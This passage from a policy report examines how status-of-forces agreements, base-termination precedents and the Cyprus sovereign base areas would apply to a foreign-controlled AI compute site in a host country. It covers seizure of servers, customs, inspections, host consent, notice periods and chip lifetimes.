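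### A court orders the servers handed over

Suppose a German publisher persuades a German court that a model trained at an American base copied its books, and the court orders the servers handed over. Germany has a more detailed treaty than most hosts, the *NATO SOFA Supplementary Agreement* of 1959, revised in 1993. The outcome depends mostly on who owns the servers.

If they belong to the American force, Article 40 bars German authorities from searching or seizing them unless the United States waives the immunity. The publisher might still get damages through the Article VIII procedure.

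If a private company owns them, the text of Article 40 does not protect them. Under Article 34, a German enforcement officer enforces civil judgments inside a base, with a representative of the force present. The company's best defence would then be secrecy. Under Article 38, a court that sees a risk of exposing an official secret must first ask the government concerned for written consent. If that government objects, the court must do everything in its power to prevent disclosure, as long as this does not impair a party's constitutional rights.

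A controller that wants protection should therefore hold the chips and the weights in the state's own name, or have the treaty cover all property that the force uses. Either would be a big change, because companies now own most of the hardware and nearly all of the leading models.

### Taxes, customs and local staff

Soldiers and the force's civilian staff pay host tax on their earnings in the host country, except for their official salaries. Host customs officers may search them and their luggage.

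Equipment rules matter more at a compute site. Article XI lets a force import equipment for its exclusive use free of customs duty and other import taxes if it presents a certificate. Germany charges 19% value-added tax on most imports, which would be $570 million on $3 billion of chips. A company could normally reclaim that tax, but an army has no taxable sales to reclaim it against, so the exemption saves it money.

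The same article makes leaving easier by letting the force re-export what it imported duty-free if it presents the certificate again. Customs officers may check that the goods match the description, which for a lorry full of servers means counting boxes and checking serial numbers without reading the disks. Official documents under official seal are exempt from customs inspection. The drafters had no reason in 1951 to consider whether an encrypted drive of model weights is a "document", so a new agreement should settle it.

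Article IX gives no exemption from taxes on local purchases and services, so a site that draws 100 megawatts would pay the host's taxes on electricity unless a separate agreement removed them.

Commercial use is also restricted. Article XI gives customs relief only to imports for the force's exclusive use. Under the German agreement, a force may not exploit its premises "for economic benefit" unless otherwise agreed. A force that sold computing time on its cluster in quiet periods would breach that rule and could also lose its customs exemption. These restrictions suit AI poorly, because the companies with the best engineers mostly want to serve customers from the same hardware.

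Local workers stay under local law. Under the NATO text, the host's legislation sets their pay and conditions. In Germany they can sue over their jobs in German courts, with the Federal Republic as defendant. They can also elect works councils, though management need not show a council classified material. A German technician who replaces failed chips at an American site would have German employment rights and none of the force's immunities.

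### How Germany got its inspectors back inside

The 1959 agreement let foreign forces in Germany apply their own safety rules inside their bases if the standards were at least as high as German ones. The French Senate later noted that many Germans disliked this arrangement, and that the governments of the federal states (*Länder*) in particular saw it as a statute for occupation forces. In June 1991, eight months after reunification, Germany asked for a revision. The parties signed one on 18 March 1993, and it took effect five years later.

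Article 53 now applies German law to the use of the bases. It makes an exception for the force's organisation and management, and for other internal matters with no foreseeable effect on third parties, neighbouring communities or the general public. Other provisions make the rule concrete:

- German federal, state and local officials can enter a base after giving notice, and without notice in an emergency, when they need to protect German interests. The force may escort them.
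- German police can act inside a base when someone endangers or violates German public order or safety there.
- German building authorities normally carry out construction. A force can do its own work where the project needs special security measures, but it must consult them and respect German building and environmental rules.
- When German law requires a permit, German authorities apply for it on the force's behalf and defend it if a neighbour objects. The force must comply strictly with the decision.

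Germany's rights have two important limits. First, all access is subject to considerations of military security, "in particular of the inviolability of classified areas ...", and disagreements go to higher authorities, not to a judge. Second, although the force must obey a permit decision, Article 53A adds that the decision "shall not be subject to enforcement". German law applies inside the bases again, but Germany mostly relies on the force to comply with permit decisions.

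Under these rules, if the local water authority suspected that warm water from a compute site's cooling system was killing fish, its inspectors could enter with notice and an escort. They could probably see the pumps, the outflow and the diesel tanks, but probably not the server halls, because the controller would classify them. If they ordered a lower discharge, the force would have to comply, which might mean running fewer chips in summer.

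From an inspection like this, the host would learn about the site's computing as well as the state of the river. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so anyone who can measure the power and the cooling can estimate how much computing the site is doing. The German agreement lists water, gas and electricity supply among the subjects on which the two sides must cooperate. A host could learn from meter readings that a large training run had started, though not what was being trained.

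Permits may be the host's strongest source of influence over the site, because no official has to enter it. A neighbour can challenge the permit for the generators, and if the challenge succeeds, the American and German authorities have to look for an alternative that German law allows. Delay is so expensive for a large site that the controller might concede a good deal to avoid a long case.

### Who decides what the site is for

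Hosts usually care most about what a base does, and Australia has the best-known formula for consenting to it. Pine Gap, a joint intelligence station near Alice Springs, has controlled American satellites and processed their signals since around 1970. Australian governments say everything there happens with their "full knowledge and concurrence".

Stephen Smith, then defence minister, defined "full knowledge" and "concurrence" in parliament in June 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its territory. Concurrence means that Australia has approved the presence of a capability or function in support of agreed goals, but it does not mean that Australia approves each task. If the United States uses Pine Gap to locate a particular telephone, Australia has agreed to the station having that ability but need not have agreed to that search.

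As far as outsiders can tell, the arrangement works because Australians work throughout the station and hold senior posts, while each country keeps a communications room that the other's staff may not enter. This puts an ally's employees next to the most secret equipment. It also makes the host share responsibility for whatever the station does, since an Australian minister who has claimed full knowledge cannot credibly plead ignorance.

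### Hosts that refused in 2026

Other hosts rely on permission instead. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested several of these hosts at once.

Spain went furthest, barring American forces from using the jointly operated bases at Rota and Morón for the attack and closing its airspace to American planes involved in it. *Europe pushes back on US military operations* (Irish and Amante, 2026) reported that Spain's defence minister said the bases could be used only for the "collective defence" of NATO allies. Some American aircraft then moved from Spain to bases in Germany and France, according to To Vima's *Europe Is Quietly Playing a Crucial Role in the Iran War*. That article, written during the war, describes Spain as the one exception to a pattern of leaders objecting without constraining operations on the ground.

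Italy applied an older rule when, on the night of 27 March, it refused to let several American aircraft land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. Its agreements with Washington allow logistical flights, but combat use needs the government's approval and, in practice, parliament's. The Americans asked when the planes were already in the air, and a defence ministry source said there was no time to consult parliament, according to Business Recorder's *Italy denied use of base to some US aircraft headed to Mideast* (2026).

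The Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said that policy had not changed and that both sides had known the rules since 1954. *Italian MOD Says No Policy Shift On U.S. Bases, Reveals Flight Statistics* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports his figures, which help explain why Italy sorts flights by category. Sigonella had 2,919 American landings in 2022, too many for a parliament to debate one by one.

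Sorting uses of a base by category works only if somebody can tell which category each use belongs to. In June the NATO secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that 500 American aircraft had used Italian bases for the war. Público's *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra* (2026) reported that Italy denied this. The Aviationist notes that American patrol aircraft and drones based at Sigonella regularly fly over the Persian Gulf area. Whether such a flight is part of a war depends on who receives the pictures.

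Britain refused to let its bases be used for the first attacks, then allowed "defensive" missions against Iranian missile launchers from RAF Fairford and from Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. Even while it refused, its bases supported the campaign indirectly, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. France did not allow Israeli planes carrying American weapons to cross its airspace. Germany said early in the war that it had placed no restrictions on Ramstein, the largest American base in Europe. Cyprus had no similar right to refuse the use of Akrotiri, which is British territory.

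These refusals made the war somewhat more awkward to fight but did not stop it. They also had precedents. France and Italy closed their airspace to an American operation against Libya in 1986, and Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Refusing does have consequences for the host. President Trump threatened to "cut off all relations" with Spain (CFR, *Europe’s Disjointed Response to the U.S.-Israeli War With Iran*). In July, RIA Novosti's *США могут вывести из Испании около двух тысяч военных, пишут СМИ* (2026), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that the United States might withdraw about 2,000 troops from Spain as punishment.

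### Can a court make the host intervene?

A host government may prefer not to ask what a base is doing. In 2014, relatives of Yemenis killed by an American drone in 2012 sued the German government to try to make it ask, arguing that the constitutional right to life obliged it to act. The United States could not steer its drones over Yemen in real time without control data that pass through a relay station at Ramstein, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that sided with the relatives.

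The courts disagreed for a decade. A court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015. In 2019 a higher court in Münster held that Germany had a duty to protect the family. Germany had to satisfy itself that the use of Ramstein complied with international law, but it did not have to forbid the drone operations, as the extracts in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* show. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that judgment in 2020.

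On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint but accepted part of their argument. According to the court's headnotes, which appear in the German case note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even in cases with a foreign element. That mandate can become a concrete duty towards particular foreigners abroad if there is, in AP's translation, a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law.

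Because the family failed on the second condition, the court left open whether relaying data through Ramstein would have satisfied the first, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*. That open question is the most important one for a compute site. A cluster that trained or ran a targeting model would contribute at least as much to a strike as a relay station does, and it could face the same claim if the strikes were systematically unlawful, but not over a single unlawful strike.

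### A demand to know what is being trained

Suppose a worried host asks what a foreign-controlled site's chips are training. Under the NATO SOFA alone, the controller could decline to answer. Under the German agreement, the host could argue that German law applies to training a dangerous model, because the training has a foreseeable effect on the public and so is no longer an internal matter. This seems to me a defensible reading of Article 53, but the controller could still classify the answer, and the dispute would go to more senior officials.

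A host that wants to know how the site is used should put that right in the agreement. Under the Australian approach, the host would place its own engineers inside, perhaps with access to the records of which jobs run on which chips but not to the weights. Each engineer could also leak information. Under the Italian approach, the host would approve ordinary work in advance and require its consent for listed categories, such as training runs above a certain size or models for weapons. Timing would be less of a problem than at Sigonella, because a large training run takes weeks or months and needs preparation, so a parliament could vote before it starts.

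Checking how the site is used would be harder, because a server hall looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. The host would depend on the controller's declarations, backed by inspectors or technical monitoring.

A refusal would also be effective only if the controller had no other site to use. American aircraft left Spain for Germany and France. The owner of a half-trained model can likewise copy the saved weights to another cluster and resume training there. The host's veto would delay the controller by perhaps a few days if a second cluster of the same size is free, but it could stop the project if the site holds a large share of the controller's chips.

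## How quickly can a host end a foreign base?

Most agreements let a host end a foreign base on six to twelve months' notice. American forces have usually left within four to fourteen months of being told to go, almost regardless of what the agreement specified. Few governments have told them to go, and those that did had much in common.

### How the agreements end

A foreign force needs permission to be in the country and a legal status while it is there. These often come from different agreements, so a host can withdraw one and keep the other. France expelled American forces in 1966 without leaving the NATO SOFA, because that treaty only settles the status of forces that a host has already agreed to admit. In 2020 the Philippines did the reverse, giving notice to end the Visiting Forces Agreement, which covers status, while keeping its defence treaty with the United States. The agreement's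 preamble, in the text published by Okinawa Prefecture, merely notes that American forces may visit "from time to time".

The most common way to leave an agreement is to give notice. Under Article XIX of the NATO SOFA (FCDO, 1955), any party can denounce the agreement once it has been in force for four years, though no ally has done so. The denunciation takes effect a year after the US government receives it, and the agreement continues among the other allies. In hostilities that the North Atlantic Treaty covers, a party can also suspend any provision on 60 days' notice. The parties negotiate disputes about the text and normally refer any they can't settle to the alliance's council, never to an outside court.

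Japan's 1960 SOFA has no notice clause. It lasts as long as the US–Japan security treaty unless both governments agree to end it sooner. Since 1970, either government has been able to end the treaty on a year's notice, which is no slower than NATO's rule. But to end the SOFA without US agreement, Japan would also have to give up the American promise to defend it.

The Philippine bases agreement of 1947 originally had a fixed term of 99 years. An exchange of notes in 1966 cut the remaining term to 25 years, after which either side could end the agreement on a year's notice, according to GAO (1992), the audit office of the US Congress.

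Some agreements have required mutual consent to end them, so in principle the foreign state could refuse to leave. France tested this in 1966, when it told allied forces to leave its territory.

A host can also end an agreement by alleging a breach. General treaty law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention, allows this if the other side violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, normally after three months' warning. None of the hosts below relied mainly on this ground. Uzbekistan complained about unpaid bills but used its notice clause, probably because giving notice did not require proving a breach.

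### Eight attempts to end an agreement

| Case | Dispute | Notice | Time to leave | Left behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, 1966–67 | De Gaulle wanted full sovereignty over French soil | About one year, against clauses requiring mutual consent | 12 months | Fixed works worth about $750 million, including other allies' share |
| Philippines, 1991–92 | Senate rejected a new ten-year treaty | One year, as agreed in 1966 | Just under 11 months | Harbour, airfields and buildings |
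| Uzbekistan, 2005 | American criticism of the Andijon killings | 180 days, under the SOFA | Under 4 months | An air base dating from Soviet times |
| Ecuador (Manta), 2009 | President Correa opposed foreign bases | Refusal to renew, over a year before expiry | About 14 months | An upgraded runway and buildings |
| Iraq, 2011 | No agreement on immunity from Iraqi courts | Fixed end date, set in 2008 | 3 years | Some 500 bases, closed or in Iraqi hands |
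| Kyrgyzstan (Manas), 2013–14 | Russian pressure and a president opposed to renewal | Just over a year; the agreement required 180 days | About 11 months | Buildings, tents and vehicles |
| Philippines, 2020 | American visa ban on an ally of President Duterte | 180 days, under the Visiting Forces Agreement | None: Manila suspended, then withdrew, the notice | Nothing |
| Niger, 2024 | Military government called the American presence illegal | "Immediate effect" | Under 5 months, with 6 allowed | Two air bases, one built for over $100 million |

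France had the strongest contractual obligation to wait but gave it the least weight. On 11 March 1966 the French Government (1966) told its allies that it was leaving NATO's integrated command. On 29 March it proposed that American forces leave by 1 April 1967. Four agreements, on a depot, air bases, a headquarters and a pipeline, were to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty unless both governments agreed otherwise. The U.S. Government (1966) offered to consent to ending them early if France would apply the exit clause of a fifth agreement, on communications, to all of them. That clause provided for a year of consultation and, if the talks failed, another year before termination.

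France refused to allow the two years. President Johnson ordered the move finished by the end of March 1967, and US forces met that deadline. GAO's *Movement Of American Forces From France (Operation FRELOC)* (1968) reports that the move involved about 70,000 people, more than 800,000 tons of supplies and some 190 installations.

The mutual-consent clauses therefore gained the United States no time, only a weak argument for compensation. In 1969 Washington claimed $378 million, of which $276 million was for the lost use of its facilities and $102 million for the cost of moving. France had already withdrawn defence disputes from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. American diplomats raised the claim at least 22 times before France agreed, late in 1974, to pay $100 million. In the Senate Committee on Finance's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975), the State Department's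 witness conceded that France had no established obligation to pay.

The Philippines used the notice clause to end the US naval base at Subic Bay after the two governments failed to agree on a longer stay. The Philippine Senate rejected the new treaty on 16 September 1991. President Aquino then proposed a three-year withdrawal, which both governments wanted. Talks collapsed in December over who would command the base during the pullout and whether nuclear weapons could pass through it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Starts Removing Gear From Subic Base* (1991). Aquino then gave one year's notice. By then the United States wanted the base less because the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and it had already decided to abandon nearby Clark Air Base after a volcano buried it in ash.

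American investment in the two bases came to $1.436 billion in removable property and $763 million in buildings and structures. About $182 million of the building work dated from 1989 to 1991, when the services still assumed they would stay. The Air Force planned to take about three quarters of its removable property from Clark. By November 1992 the Navy was loading the last of its "moveable assets" at Subic, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As US Closes Subic Base, Filipinos Greet Investors*.

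Uzbekistan used its contractual right to close the American base at Karshi-Khanabad, but it had begun restricting the base's operations before giving notice. The SOFA of October 2001 was open-ended, required 180 days' notice to terminate, and allowed up to 1,500 American troops at the base. In May 2005 Uzbek forces killed hundreds of civilians in the city of Andijon, by many witnesses' accounts, and Washington backed calls for an investigation. In mid-June the Uzbek government restricted night flights and heavy cargo aircraft. It gave notice on 29 July, the day after a flight took Andijon refugees to Romania, according to *Uzbekistan’s Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad* (Nichol, 2006). Uzbek officials' stated reason was that the base had achieved its purpose, as *Uzbeks ask U.S. to leave Karshi-Khanabad* (Garamone, 2005) reported at the time. American operations there ended on 21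 November, about two months before the deadline.

In March 2024 Niger's military government revoked its status agreement with the United States "with immediate effect", claiming that Washington had imposed it unilaterally in 2012 and that Niger did not know how many Americans were in the country, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Niger was arguing that the agreement had never been valid, rather than that Washington had broken it. About 1,000 American troops stayed while the two sides negotiated. In May they agreed on a deadline of 15 September, and both delegations guaranteed the troops' safety until then, as JURIST's *US agrees to withdraw troops from Niger* (2024) reported. The deadline fell six months after the revocation, which is almost exactly the notice a normal 180-day clause would have given. The Americans left the base in Niamey on 7 July and the drone base at Agadez on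 5 August, according to U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* (2024).

### When immunity or money decided it

Iraq is the clearest case of a dispute over troops' legal status ending a military presence. A 2008 agreement required all American forces to leave by 31 December 2011, but both governments considered keeping several thousand as trainers. The Obama administration wanted Iraq's parliament to approve their immunity from Iraqi courts, because Iraqi judges might not honor a promise from the prime minister alone. In October 2011 Iraq's party leaders accepted trainers but refused the immunity, and the last American convoy left on 18 December.

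Immunity may not have been the only reason American troops left Iraq in 2011, because leaders in both countries had promised their voters a withdrawal. Washington also later compromised on how immunity was granted. When American troops returned after Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, it accepted legal protections through an exchange of diplomatic notes, without the Iraqi parliamentary vote it had previously insisted on.

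Ecuador let its agreement with the United States run out. The agreement, which ran for ten years from 1999, allowed American anti-drug flights from the airfield at Manta. Rafael Correa promised in his 2006 campaign not to renew it, and the Americans handed the site back in September 2009, two months before the agreement expired. Ecuador had banned foreign bases in its 2008 constitution, and in November 2025 voters refused to lift the ban.

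Kyrgyzstan ended the American agreement for the Manas air base in 2009, after Russia provided about $450 million in aid. It then let the base continue under a new name for a higher rent, according to Lang (2013), in *Kyrgyzstan has terminated the agreement with the US*. The rent rose from about $17 million to $60 million a year. Under the new terms, either side could leave on 180 days' written notice, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Kyrgyzstan terminated the agreement again in June 2013, with more than a year's notice. Lang thought this decision might also be reversed, but it was not. The Americans handed over symbolic keys on 3 June 2014, five weeks early, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Vacates Manas Airbase in Kyrgyzstan* (2014).

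The Philippines gave notice in 2020 but did not end its agreement. Duterte had long wanted to depend less on Washington, but the immediate cause was the cancelled visa of Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had led the police in Duterte's drug war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What If the Philippines Ends the Visiting Forces Agreement?* (2020). Many Philippine defence officials and senators wanted to keep the agreement. On 2 June, with more than two months of the 180 days left, the government suspended the termination because of "political and other developments" in the region, according to Philstar's *Scrapping the Philippines-US Visiting Forces Agreement* (2020). It withdrew the notice in July 2021 and gave American forces access to four more sites in 2023. The notice period was useful here because it gave both governments time to change their minds.

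### Why Okinawa's bases stayed

Protest alone has not removed the American bases from Okinawa. The prefecture has 0.6% of Japan's land but about 70% of the area in the country that American forces use exclusively. After the rape of a schoolgirl in 1995, tens of thousands of people demonstrated, and in a 1996 referendum 89% of voters supported reducing the bases and revising the SOFA. In 2019, 72% voted against the landfill for a new marine air base at Henoko.

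In 1995 the governor, Masahide Ota, also tried a legal route by refusing to sign leases for base land on behalf of landowners who had refused to renew them. Japan's Supreme Court ruled against him in 1996. In 1997 parliament changed the law so that the forces could keep using land after a lease expired.

A change of national government did not close the Futenma air base in Okinawa either. Yukio Hatoyama became prime minister in 2009 after promising to move the base out of Okinawa, but he gave up in May 2010, citing the need for deterrence, and resigned within days. Futenma is still open, although Japan and the United States first promised in 1996 to return it within five to seven years.

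Three things seem to keep the bases there. Japanese governments fear China and North Korea and think American forces deter both. They also spend heavily to keep the arrangement tolerable, on rent to landowners, grants to towns near the bases and roughly ¥211 billion a year towards the American forces' costs in Japan. Finally, the national government holds the power to end the security treaty, and most of the people who live near the bases make up about 1% of the national electorate.

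Other hosts have also stopped short of expulsion. In Greece, Andreas Papandreou won the 1981 election promising to remove the American bases, but signed a new agreement on them two years later. In a 1988 agreement, Spain made the United States withdraw 72 fighter aircraft from Torrejón, near Madrid, but let it keep using the bases at Rota and Morón. After protests in South Korea in 2002, the main American garrison moved to a larger base south of Seoul, mostly at Korean expense. Uzbekistan expelled the Americans, but a month after they left it signed an agreement that let Germany stay at its small base in Termez, as Nichol notes.

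### Is a SOFA fragile?

A fair test of whether SOFAs are fragile would count the years in which hosts could have ended an agreement and didn't. People who call SOFAs fragile usually have cases like Niger in mind, which made headlines, whereas nobody reports that Japan's SOFA has lasted another year.

This report has no exact count of evictions, but a rough estimate puts the chance that a given host evicts American forces at about 5% over five years. The estimate assumes that American forces were based in an average of 40 countries between 1966 and 2026 and that hosts evicted them 24 times, or once every 100 country-years. Both figures are guesses, and 24 is more than three times the seven completed departures in the table.

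Individual hosts differ widely from that average. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan each evicted the United States once in about 16 years of combined hosting. That is roughly 12% a year, or nearly even odds of eviction within five years. Two countries chosen because they evicted the United States are a very poor sample, so the true rate for similar hosts is presumably lower. It would still be surprising if it were as low as Japan's.

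Comparative research helps explain the difference. Kent Calder, in *Embattled Garrisons* (2007), finds that bases are most at risk when the host's regime changes, especially when a dictatorship falls, and more secure where American forces first arrived as occupiers who displaced an unpopular regime. Alexander Cooley, in *Base Politics* (2008), stresses how much the host's rulers depend politically on the base and how credible the country's institutions make its promises. He argues that established democracies are the most reliable hosts, democratizing countries are the most likely to reopen a deal, and autocrats keep a deal while it is useful to them.

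Andrew Yeo's *Activists, Alliances, and Anti-U.S. Base Protests* (2011) compares protest movements in the Philippines, Japan, Ecuador, Italy and South Korea. The movements succeeded where the host's political elite disagreed about whether the country needed the United States for security, and mostly failed where the elite agreed that it did. This pattern fits Manila in 1991 and Okinawa fairly well. Since Yeo chose places with large protests, his cases can't be used to estimate how often bases provoke no protest.

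These findings suggest that whether a base lasts depends mostly on the host's politics, and I think the cases above support that. France broke clauses that required mutual consent, while a status agreement that Manila could end in 180 days stayed in force under a president who wanted to end it. The legal text still affected details such as who could claim compensation and the date planners worked towards. But a controller choosing between a ten-year term in an unstable autocracy and a one-year notice clause in an established ally should probably choose the ally.

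### How notice compares with the life of a chip

AI chips have a much shorter useful life than runways. In their 2025 accounts, Amazon depreciated many of its servers over five years, Meta over five and a half, and Alphabet over six. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic because Nvidia now releases better chips so often. If chips last five years, 180 days' notice covers about 10% of their working life and a year's notice covers 20%.

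Removing the chips should not be the bottleneck. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 chips, draws roughly 130 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. After allowing for the power used by cooling and other overheads, a 100-megawatt site would hold around 600 such racks. Together they would weigh a little over 800 tonnes, about a thousandth of what the Americans had to clear from France. A careful crew could presumably disconnect, drain and pack them within a few months. Copying a model's weights to another site would be much faster, taking about half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second line for a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

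Finding a new site with power for the racks is harder. If the controller starts building a replacement only when notice arrives, and construction takes the 24 months typical of American projects, the chips will sit idle for about 18 months after a 180-day notice period ends, or for 12 months after a one-year period. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay implies that the 18-month gap would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than $800 million.

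Some companies build much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got 100,000 chips running in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. A controller with spare powered space elsewhere might lose only weeks. The planners moving US forces out of France had no spare space ready, and the Defense Department did not authorise a new general depot in England until December 1966, less than four months before the deadline. The Army also lost track of $107 million of stock because of a programming error, and had found only $32 million of it by the time of GAO's review. Losing track of chips would be worse, because an inspector under an AI treaty would have to account for each one.

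Two years' notice, which France refused in 1966, would roughly match the time it takes to build a replacement. The agreement would also need to prevent the host from making the site useless before the notice period ends. Uzbekistan restricted flights six weeks before it gave notice. A host could do the same to a compute site by limiting its electricity or refusing visas, so the agreement should guarantee electricity and visas until the last day, along with the right to export the machines.

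Base agreements normally use one of two rules for property left behind. Either the host pays the residual value of what the foreign state built, or the foreign state may remove what it likes and owes nothing for restoring the site. American negotiators have generally sought residual value when the United States expected to stay for a long time and invest heavily, according to the State Department's note to the Senate committee. An agreement for a compute site could use both rules, with the foreign state removing its chips and the host paying residual value for buildings and substations.

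A foreign operator may be unable to remove its equipment if the host wants it too. GAO found that when American forces left Thailand in the 1970s, they lent the Thai government parts of a communications system that the United States still needed, because the Thais also needed it. A host that depends on a cluster for its hospitals or army would have the same reason to object to its removal.

The controller's loss also depends heavily on when the notice arrives. If a host gives a year's notice when the chips are four years old, the controller loses little besides the building, but just after a refit it could lose most of its investment. The agreement could bar termination for a few years after each major installation of chips, much as the NATO SOFA barred denunciation for its first four years. A host could still break that promise, as France did, so the controller would also want compensation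 that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill, such as money held in a third country.

The short life of chips also limits what a host can gain by threatening to close the site. A cluster needs new chips every few years, and a controller that no longer trusts the host can stop sending them. A mine or a runway, by contrast, keeps its value for decades after the foreign investor has paid for it.

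## How did Britain keep two areas of Cyprus outside the new republic?

Cyprus cannot give Britain notice to leave Akrotiri and Dhekelia, because the two areas have never belonged to the republic. Britain occupied the island in 1878 and annexed it in 1914. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept about 3% of the land as its own territory and handed over the rest.

### What the republic received

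The Cyprus Act, a British statute of July 1960, defined the republic's territory as the whole island except the two areas. Britain, Greece, Turkey and Cyprus used the same definition in the *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* (1960), which they signed on 16 August. Under Article 1, the areas "shall remain under the sovereignty of the United Kingdom". Because Britain never transferred them, the republic had nothing to lease or cede back, and Britain holds them without rent, a fixed term or a notice clause. The UK Supreme Court reasoned in *R (on the application of Tag Eldin Ramadan Bashir and others)* (2018) that the areas' status did not change in 1960, when they became all that remained of Britain's dependent territory of Cyprus.

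Other parts of the treaty made the areas usable as bases. Article 2 requires the republic to "co-operate fully" in keeping the bases secure and working. Annex A bars it from claiming a corridor of territorial sea off each area, so a ship or a data cable can arrive without crossing Cypriot territorial waters. Unlike the NATO SOFA, the treaty also provides a tribunal for disputes about the treaty that the governments cannot settle. Under Article 10, the tribunal has one member from each of the four states and a chair nominated by the president of the International Court of Justice.

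Britain and Cyprus also exchanged notes about the areas' future. Britain stated that it did not intend to give up its sovereignty or "effective control", and Cyprus promised not to demand that it do so. They agreed that if Britain's military needs changed and it decided to give up sovereignty or control over any or all of the areas, the republic would receive what Britain gave up. So Britain can keep the land or return it, but cannot pass it to an ally or a coalition.

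In the Treaty of Guarantee, signed the same day, Cyprus, Greece and Turkey undertook to respect the integrity of the areas and guaranteed Britain's use of its rights in the republic. This gave Britain a claim against all three states if any of them interfered. (Whether Britain could lawfully split the colony at all is a separate question about decolonisation.)

### Britain's rights on the republic's soil

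Britain also needed places outside the two areas, such as a radar site on Mount Olympus and part of Nicosia airfield. Annex B lists these "Sites" and lets Britain use them without "restriction or interference" for as long as it needs them for the treaty's purposes. British forces police the Sites and can keep people out. Cypriot officials need British consent to enter on duty, and Britain may not unreasonably withhold it.

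After consulting the republic, Britain can add "small Sites" that it considers technically necessary, even if the republic does not agree. This power might cover a relay station for a compute site but is unlikely to cover a campus.

Annex C is a status-of-forces agreement that covers both the republic and the British base areas. It treats British soldiers in Limassol as a visiting force in the republic, and Greek, Turkish or Cypriot soldiers on duty in Akrotiri as a visiting force on British territory. Commonwealth forces that serve alongside the British can share Britain's rights in the republic, but American forces would need their own agreement with Cyprus for anything they did outside the base areas.

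### Appendix O, limit by limit

Britain told Cyprus how it meant to run the areas in a declaration that officials call Appendix O. Its stated aims are to use the areas effectively as military bases, co-operate fully with the republic, and protect the people who live or work there. It then lists seven things that Britain intends not to do.

1. Develop the areas "for other than military purposes".
2. Set up and administer "colonies". Britain still describes the areas as bases rather than colonial territories.
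3. Create customs posts or other frontier barriers with the republic. Inconspicuous pillars mark the boundary, so a compute site would need its own fence.
4. Set up or allow civilian businesses, whether in trade or in industry, unless they are "connected with military requirements", or otherwise damage the island's economic unity.
5. Establish commercial or civilian seaports or airports. An engineer on an ordinary flight therefore lands in the republic and passes its immigration officers.
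6. Allow new settlement, except for temporary purposes. Engineers could come on postings, but a company could not build a permanent town for them.
7. Expropriate private land, except for military purposes and with fair compensation.

The declaration also sets out nineteen positive intentions. Cypriots are to have free access to the areas, subject to military and security needs, and the law that applies to Cypriots there is to be as close as possible to the republic's.

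### Does Appendix O bind Britain?

The form of the declaration favours Britain. It states an "intention", and Cyprus merely took "due note" of it in reply. The declaration is not one of the treaty's annexes, which Article 11 makes an integral part of the treaty, so the Article 10 tribunal may have no power over a breach of it. The British Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Seventh Report* called the declaration a "policy declaration".

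Britain's conduct, however, suggests that its declaration is more than a statement of policy. Its covering note said it was "determined to stand by that declaration". In a 2003 memorandum about asylum seekers, Britain and Cyprus recorded that Britain "has committed itself" to the limits on development and settlement. Two years later, the Foreign Office cited the ban on settlement to the UN refugee agency as a reason not to extend the Refugee Convention to the areas. Having relied on the ban when it was convenient, Britain would struggle to call it mere policy later. International law can also hold a state to a unilateral promise. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

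The Cypriot parliament went further in 2005, when it resolved that Britain has only as much sovereignty as its military purposes require. Britain rejects this, and the treaty's text supports Britain, since Article 1 attaches no condition to "sovereignty". Appendix O is probably best read as a binding promise about how Britain uses the land, not a limit on its title. If Britain broke the promise, Cyprus would have a grievance and perhaps a legal claim, but it would not get the land.

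### A general as governor

The areas cover 98 square miles (about 254 square kilometres), divided almost equally between Akrotiri and Dhekelia. Private owners hold about 60% of the land, according to the SBA Administration's *Background*. The Ministry of Defence owns or leases about 20%, and the rest is Crown land such as forests, roads and a salt lake. The boundaries exclude most of the towns and villages that existed in 1960, and the villages of Ormidhia and Xylotymbou and a power station are enclaves of the republic inside Dhekelia. Even so, about 12,000 Cypriots live in the areas, alongside close to 4,000 British personnel and dependants, according to *Overseas bases in focus* (2021), by the British military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command.

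The Administrator is the commander of British forces in Cyprus, who has the executive and law-making powers of a colonial governor and reports to the Defence Secretary, not to the Foreign Office. The areas hold no elections of their own. Their Cypriot residents vote in the republic, pay taxes to it and use its schools and hospitals.

The law of the areas is the law of the colony of Cyprus as it stood in August 1960, with later changes by the Administrator. Much of it copies the republic's law, and the SBA Administration delegates many functions to Cypriot officials. But the Administrator can legislate in Britain's interest. In 2012 an ordinance froze the pay of Cypriots who worked for the bases. They challenged it in the areas' Senior Judges' Court and lost, as Landmark Chambers reported in *Senior Judges’ Court of the Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus dismisses judicial review*. Under this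 model, Cypriot technicians at a compute site would work for an employer that also writes the employment law, whereas German staff at an American base keep the protection of German law.

### Which court tries whom

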